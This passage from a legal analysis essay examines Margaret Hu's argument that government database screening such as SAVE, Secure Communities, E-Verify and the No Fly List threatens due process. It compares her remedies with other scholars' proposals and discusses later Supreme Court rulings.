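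One part of the majority's reasoning helps Hu. The government argued that the groups had no right to sue because SAVE had not injured their members. The majority disagreed, pointing to a Louisiana voter whose Social Security records did not show that she had become a citizen, and who would probably have had to supply extra proof. The Supreme Court counted having to supply it as an injury, even though she had not lost her registration. This is close to Hu's complaint about being "guilty until proven innocent", but it only settles who may sue. A plaintiff could have such an injury without having lost a liberty that the due process clauses protect.

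SAVE now fits Hu's theory better than it did in 2015. Florida and Colorado had started with people whom some record described as foreign. A state that uploads its entire voter roll checks everyone on it, at almost no extra cost, using records that another agency collected for another purpose. In March 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to use SAVE and other federal data to compile lists of the adult citizens in each state. If officials come to rely on those lists, citizens missing from the records will have to get themselves added.

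### Secure Communities

When local police arrest someone, they scan the person's fingerprints and send them to the FBI for a criminal record check. Under Secure Communities, the FBI passes the prints to DHS, which compares them with its own fingerprint database. If the prints match a record there, staff at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) search other records to decide whether the person is in the country unlawfully. ICE may then issue a detainer, which asks the jail to hold the person until ICE officers can take custody.

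A match does not mean that somebody has broken immigration law. The DHS database held fingerprints from over 91 million people, including travellers and applicants for immigration benefits, so many naturalised citizens were in it. A match may also identify the right person but link to a file that is years out of date. James Makowski, adopted from India as a baby by an American family, became a citizen at age one. According to his lawyer, the government never updated his immigration records, and he spent two months in a maximum-security prison.

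U.S. citizens mistakenly held on immigration holds have to prove their citizenship from jail. Los Angeles police arrested Antonio Montejano for shoplifting after he bought $600 worth of goods but left without paying for some sweets and a $10 bottle of perfume. A judge ordered his release, but the jail kept him on an immigration hold until the American Civil Liberties Union brought ICE his passport and birth certificate. Officials had mistakenly deported him in 1996 and never corrected the record.

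Hu reports that ICE may have apprehended about 3,600 US citizens through the programme by April 2011. Researchers at Berkeley's Warren Institute estimated that figure from a random sample of 375 people whose fingerprints had matched. Six of them, or 1.6%, were citizens whom ICE had apprehended, and the researchers applied that share to the whole programme. One citizen more or fewer in the sample would have changed the estimate by 600, and sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from about 1,300 to 7,800.

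W.D. Reasoner and Jessica Vaughan of the Center for Immigration Studies, which favours lower immigration, published a critique of the study in December 2011. By Hu's account, they concluded that ICE had not detained or deported any citizens, which is harder to believe than the study's figure of 3,600. Mark Lyttle, who was born in North Carolina and spoke no Spanish, was deported to Mexico in 2008 and wandered through Central America for 125 days before a US consular office confirmed his citizenship. ICE's records also show detainers against 834 citizens between fiscal years 2008 and 2012. This is the best of Hu's figures because it is a count, though a detainer does not always lead to detention.

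Hu adds that the programme "mistakenly targeted" up to 5,880 citizens, but admits that ICE seems to have identified them as citizens before detaining any of them. If most were naturalised citizens whose fingerprints were properly on file, the later check worked as it should.

Algorithms play a small part in Hu's individual cases. Jakadrien Turner, a fifteen-year-old from Texas, gave the police a false name that belonged to an undocumented immigrant. The government deported her to Colombia even though her fingerprints did not match that name. Heeding the fingerprint check would have prevented her deportation. Geraldo Gonzales was born in California, but somebody had written on his arrest report that he was born in Mexico. Romy Campos, a dual citizen, had once entered the country on her Spanish passport. Police arrested Hector Veloz in 2006, two years before Secure Communities began. The case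 of St. Pierre's two spaces is similar. The linked databases passed the original mistakes on to officials and employers who acted on them, but did not cause those mistakes.

When DHS renamed the programme in 2014, it told ICE to focus on people convicted of specified crimes. It also told ICE to replace most requests to hold people with requests to be notified of their release, after federal courts had found constitutional problems with the holds. President Trump restored the name and the broader approach in January 2017, and President Biden revoked that order in 2021. Fingerprint sharing continued throughout. In 2021 the GAO reported that ICE had arrested 674 potential US citizens, and deported 70, between fiscal year 2015 and early 2020, though not all of those cases began with a fingerprint match.

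A wrong record can have worse consequences since the Laken Riley Act of January 2025, which requires the immigration authorities to detain people who are in the country unlawfully and have been arrested for theft or shoplifting, even if no court has convicted them. The Act doesn't apply to citizens, but somebody in Montejano's position would first have to convince ICE that he was a citizen.

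## Hu's legal argument, her remedies and the response

Jessica St. Pierre was flagged because of two stray spaces that nobody noticed, and James Makowski because of a file that nobody had updated. Better procedures would probably have helped them both, but Hu argues that courts should rely mainly on substantive due process.

Her best reason is that a court reviewing procedure takes the screening itself for granted. If a state runs its whole voter roll through SAVE, the court will ask whether the letter to flagged voters was clear and gave them enough time, but not why registered voters should have to answer it at all. Improving the letter wouldn't resolve that second question, though a court that did ask it might still side with the state.

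Hu also argues that the harm is systemic, so courts should look at these programmes together. She cites the legal scholar Richard Fallon, who saw a "strikingly managerial aspect" in due process doctrine, meaning that courts use it to keep government in order as well as to right individual wrongs. But Fallon's point doesn't favour substantive over procedural due process. Crawford and Schultz's *Big Data and Due Process* (2014) cites the same page to support a procedural scheme.

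Courts also decide claims by particular plaintiffs against particular agencies, and they can be wary of broad attacks on even one programme. Hu's approach would require a broader challenge than the one in *Elhady*, a watchlist case. In that case, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit (2021) contrasted the plaintiffs' "across-the-board attack" with "more focused individual challenges" and said the plaintiffs faced a demanding standard.

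Her remaining reason is secrecy, because a hearing is of little use to people who cannot see the data or the method that singled them out. Secrecy is still a problem for people on the No Fly List. The advocacy group Papers, Please! (2026) describes a US citizen named bin Khalid, who has family in Pakistan and must now fly to Mexico or Canada and cross the border by land whenever he comes home. An appeals court reviewing a listing like his sees only a record that TSA selects.

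Secrecy would hinder strict scrutiny too, since judges would have to rely on much of the same hidden evidence. But some of the evidence about a whole programme is general, such as how often the list is wrong, or what a flying ban achieves that a thorough search would not. A plaintiff could argue about that without seeing his own file.

Hu turns to due process partly because the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches and seizures, offers little help outside law enforcement. She also notes that when a specific amendment covers what the government did, courts apply that amendment instead of substantive due process. Her theory therefore probably doesn't cover much of her "No Citizenship List", because holding Makowski or Antonio Montejano in jail is a Fourth Amendment seizure.

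### The informational privacy cases

Hu looks for precedent in three Supreme Court cases on whether the Constitution protects personal information from the government. She calls this approach "speculative but perhaps necessary".

In *Whalen v. Roe* (1977), patients and doctors challenged a New York database of everyone who received prescriptions for certain dangerous drugs. The Court acknowledged an interest in keeping personal matters private but upheld the law, partly because the state guarded the records carefully. In *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977), the former president objected to a law that let government archivists go through his papers and tapes. He also lost, partly because nobody could separate out the private material without looking at it. In *NASA v. Nelson* (2011), contract workers objected to questions about drug use in a background check. The Court assumed,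 without deciding, that a right to informational privacy exists, and held that the questions did not violate it. Justices Scalia and Thomas would have held that no such right exists.

Hu takes from these cases the questions of whether the government has protected the data against unauthorised access and disclosure, and whether privacy laws have kept up with what the technology can do. She suggests that the justices in *Nelson* may have thought it unwise to reject the right when nobody yet understood big data, though she admits the case doesn't show they would extend due process.

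The people claiming privacy lost all three cases. Hu thinks the Court was swayed in *Nixon* and *Whalen* by the government's use of the least intrusive means available, and she says future plaintiffs will have a stronger case if they can propose a less intrusive alternative. That is a fair reading of *Nixon*, but not of *Whalen*, where the Court said judges could not strike down such a law simply because they found it unnecessary. In *Nelson*, the Court expressly refused to make the government show that its questions were the least restrictive means. The cases therefore give little support for strict scrutiny.

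They also concern a different kind of harm. The patients in *Whalen* feared that the state would leak true and embarrassing facts about them, whereas St. Pierre lost her job because a comparison failed. A right to informational privacy fits the new version of SAVE better, which pools citizens' records on a huge scale.

### What her remedies would change

Hu's most ambitious proposal is for courts to recognise freedom from big data blacklisting as a fundamental liberty. Walter Penn could then sue over his watchlist match before he had missed a flight, if he could find out about it. Establishing that his liberty was at stake wouldn't clear his name, but the government would have to justify what it had done.

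The government would have to justify E-Verify under strict scrutiny, by showing that its reliance on big data was necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. If E-Verify failed that test, the government would have to redesign it or give it up. Either change would help every new hire, including the many workers who never hear about a mismatch. But if E-Verify passed, St. Pierre would be no better off, because the ruling wouldn't correct anybody's record.

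For the No Fly List, the programme in which officials make the gravest accusations, Hu's fallback is a procedural remedy. The government could use "small data processes and human intelligence" to nominate people and hear their appeals, and let them question witnesses and challenge the evidence. The first change would apparently make little difference, since officials already nominate people by hand. Letting people question witnesses and challenge the evidence could have changed a great deal for Raymond Knaeble, who never got to question anyone about why he was listed, but the Ninth Circuit refused that remedy in *Kashem*.

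Hu also calls for more transparency and for regular evaluation of how reliable the programmes are. These measures would not get anyone's job back, but Congress could order them without a new constitutional right. Westat's study of E-Verify shows how useful such evaluation can be.

### The case for better procedures

Other scholars think due process can cope with these systems if courts and agencies update the procedures. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron began with the software that states use to decide who gets public benefits. Programmers can change the rules when they translate them into code. Colorado's system imposed unlawful income and asset limits on breast cancer patients and asked food stamp applicants whether they were beggars. An official hearing an appeal may then assume the computer is right, a habit known as automation bias.

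Citron proposes several safeguards:

- Every system should keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision.
- Hearing officers should get training on automation bias, and should explain in detail why they relied on a computer's result.
- Agencies should publish the source code and test the software on difficult cases before launch and after every change of policy.
- They should not automate decisions that call for human judgement.

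In St. Pierre's case, an audit trail could have shown exactly what her employer had typed, and a test with a few surnames like hers might have caught the problem before she was hired.

Citron also answers Hu's point about systemic harm. Under the usual *Mathews* balancing test, paying an expert to examine a whole computer system looks too expensive for one person's appeal. Citron would have courts also count the future benefits to other people, because if the expert finds a fault that affects thousands of them, the cost per person is small. One appeal could then lead to a repair for everyone affected, without a new fundamental right.

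Citron's proposals are weaker on the No Fly List. She accepts that national security may outweigh both advance notice and the publication of code. She suggests giving independent advisory boards test data that includes false matches, so that officials can make the system more accurate. Better accuracy would help Penn, but not somebody the government meant to list.

Crawford and Schultz build on Citron's work but write mainly about private companies. Their best-known example is the retailer Target, which used customers' purchases to predict which of them were pregnant. Target had never collected that fact, so rules about collecting personal data did not apply. Crawford and Schultz would therefore attach rights to the prediction and what a company does with it. People would get notice of a proposed action, the data behind it, a statement of reasons and an unbiased decision-maker. They could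 demand more protection when the conclusion was more serious or stigmatising.

Crawford and Schultz's scheme would cover the private scoring that Hu leaves out, but it would need legislation or regulation, because the Constitution does not restrain companies. They doubt that a right to call witnesses would work for big data systems. They may be right about shopping predictions, but a No Fly listing may rest on an informant's claims, and the listed person has good reason to want to question that informant.

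Manta and Robertson (2016), in *Secret Jurisdiction*, are closer to Hu. They agree that ordinary procedural review fails when the evidence is secret. They propose a single standard that combines the two kinds of due process. Before seriously restricting someone's liberty, the government would need stronger evidence than reasonable suspicion and would have to show that the restriction improves security.

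Manta and Robertson doubt that it could. They report that people in the terrorist database who tried to buy guns succeeded 90% of the time, and that some people in it had clearance to work in secure areas of airports. Law enforcement agencies have also left some of the most dangerous people off the No Fly List to avoid tipping off the airlines. The gun figure is less damning than it looks, because being on the watchlist did not by itself make it illegal to buy a gun, but the airport clearances are harder to explain.

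For people like Knaeble, this is a more practical proposal than Hu's. It relies on the freedom to travel, which courts already recognise, and a judge could apply it to one person's case. It would put the risk of weak secret evidence on the government instead of the traveller. But it would help people flagged by mistake by E-Verify or SAVE much less, since their problem is usually a bad record. And the Ninth Circuit has since upheld the reasonable suspicion standard for the No Fly List.

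The two camps may be closer than Hu's contrast suggests. In *The Automated Administrative State*, Citron and Ryan Calo later argued that agencies should adopt new tools only when the tools strengthen the agencies' legitimacy. Like Hu, they ask whether an agency should use a tool at all.

### How far the new right would reach

Hu would apply strict scrutiny very widely. She says any use of mass data surveillance to decide who is eligible for "rights or privileges" may raise a constitutional problem. Many states, for example, check applicants for driving licences against SAVE, and other agencies check records before paying benefits. If courts applied strict scrutiny to all these checks, they would have to strike down much routine administration or make the test much easier to pass.

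Courts could limit the right to cases where officials stop people from doing something they could otherwise do freely, and require those people to prove that the database is wrong. The right would still cover someone who is dismissed from a job, removed from the voter roll or barred from flying, but not someone who only receives a question from a tax office. However, it would again depend on the consequences that Hu wanted to treat as secondary. Narrowing the right would make it easier to define, but it would then add less to existing claims about work, voting and travel.

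The Supreme Court has also become less receptive to new rights. When Hu wrote, it had just recognised same-sex marriage in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, and she quotes its language about dignity and autonomy. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. The majority held that a right the Constitution does not mention must be deeply rooted in the nation's history and essential to its "scheme of ordered liberty". It said it was not casting doubt on precedents unrelated to abortion, so *Obergefell* still stands, but new rights are now much harder to establish.

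This is awkward for Hu, who argues that courts should recognise the right because the threat is new. She could reply that the freedom is old, since Americans have long expected to travel and work without first clearing their names. But courts usually want a precise description of the right, and nobody can point to a long tradition of freedom from database screening.

*Dobbs* also complicates Hu's use of *Whalen*. The majority criticised *Roe v. Wade* for confusing two kinds of privacy, shielding information and being free to make important personal decisions. Hu also combines the two when she uses cases about shielding information to protect people's freedom to act.

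Hu cites a 2010 proposal by the legal scholar Aaron Caplan that might work better. Caplan argued that courts should treat freedom from attainder as a liberty interest. A bill of attainder is a law that singles out people for punishment without a trial. The original Constitution forbids such laws, which gives the proposed interest clear historical roots. The idea suits the No Fly List but fits E-Verify poorly, because E-Verify does not start from a list of names.

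*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) raises the separate problem of who can sue. The credit agency had compared its customers' first and last names with a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals, and marked thousands of credit files as potential matches. Sergio Ramirez found out about his alert when a car dealer refused to sell to him. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people with the same kind of alert. The Supreme Court held that 1,853 of them had suffered a real injury because TransUnion had sent their reports to businesses. It held that the other 6,332 had not, because nobody outside the company had seen their misleading alerts.

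The case involved a private company and a federal statute, so it doesn't settle what counts as a constitutional liberty. But its rule about who may sue also applies to claims against the government. An unseen flag in a database will rarely justify damages, although a serious and imminent risk of future harm can support a request for a court order. This weakens Hu's claim that the flag itself is the primary loss.

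But part of the ruling helps her. The 1,853 class members did not each have to prove that a lender or dealer had turned them away, only that TransUnion had sent the label to somebody who might act on it. By the same reasoning, St. Pierre may have suffered an injury when her employer received the mismatch, before it dismissed her. She would still have to overcome *Paul v. Davis* to show that the injury deprived her of a protected liberty.

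### Reception and Hu's later work

The fullest response to the article seems to be a 2018 review by the legal scholar Frank Pasquale in Jotwell, an online journal. Its full name is The Journal of Things We Like (Lots), so readers should expect praise. Pasquale calls the article "visionary" and says he plans to teach it alongside *Paul v. Davis*, the case Hu leaves out. He considers the Supreme Court's rule on stigma out of date, but does not explain how her claim would succeed under it.

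Pasquale's support carries some weight because he had previously favoured a procedural solution. *The Scored Society* (Citron and Pasquale, 2014) argued that regulators should test scoring systems and that people should be able to challenge their scores. In his review, Pasquale accepts that procedural reforms may not go far enough. He compares the worst blacklisting programmes to laws that courts have struck down under substantive due process, such as a ban on teaching foreign languages.

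Pasquale also argues in Jotwell that the people harmed are "invisible minorities", who cannot organise politically because they may not know that they have been flagged or who else has been. This is his answer to the possible objection that voters and legislators should decide how much screening to allow. It is persuasive for the secret watchlist, but less so for E-Verify and SAVE, which advocacy groups have fought in public for years.

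Pasquale hoped that lawyers would use Hu's ideas in court, but no court appears to have adopted her proposed right. Detailed criticism also seems scarce, although that doesn't mean other scholars agree with her. Some mentions of her article don't discuss its argument. The blog post *Big Data and Small Data* (2016), for example, just reproduces her abstract.

In her later article "Algorithmic Jim Crow" (2017), Hu argued from equality rather than liberty. Under the Jim Crow laws, Southern states separated people by race and claimed to treat them equally. Hu warned that database vetting could do the reverse, by putting everyone through the same check and then excluding some groups far more often. E-Verify, whose error rates differ between groups, is an example. An equality claim doesn't require courts to recognize a new liberty. But under *Washington v. Davis* (1976), plaintiffs generally have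 to prove that the government meant to discriminate, and unequal error rates alone are not enough.

In "The Ironic Privacy Act" (2019), Hu argued that the Department of Homeland Security needed express permission from Congress to collect social media data for immigration vetting. The department had announced the plan in a notice required by the Privacy Act of 1974, which was meant to protect people's records, but Hu argued that a notice was not enough. The litigation over SAVE shows that relying on statutes can work but has limits. The Privacy Act helped to win the first ruling, but another statute probably overrides it.

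William & Mary Law School's list of Hu's publications also includes a 2017 article proposing a Fourth Amendment test for cybersurveillance, and later work on biometrics, facial recognition and AI governance. She has testified to a Senate committee about AI and to a House committee about the sale of genetic data in the bankruptcy of the testing company 23andMe. Judging by their titles, none of the listed publications provides the detailed due process analysis of each blacklisting programme that she had left for later, though some may contain parts of it.
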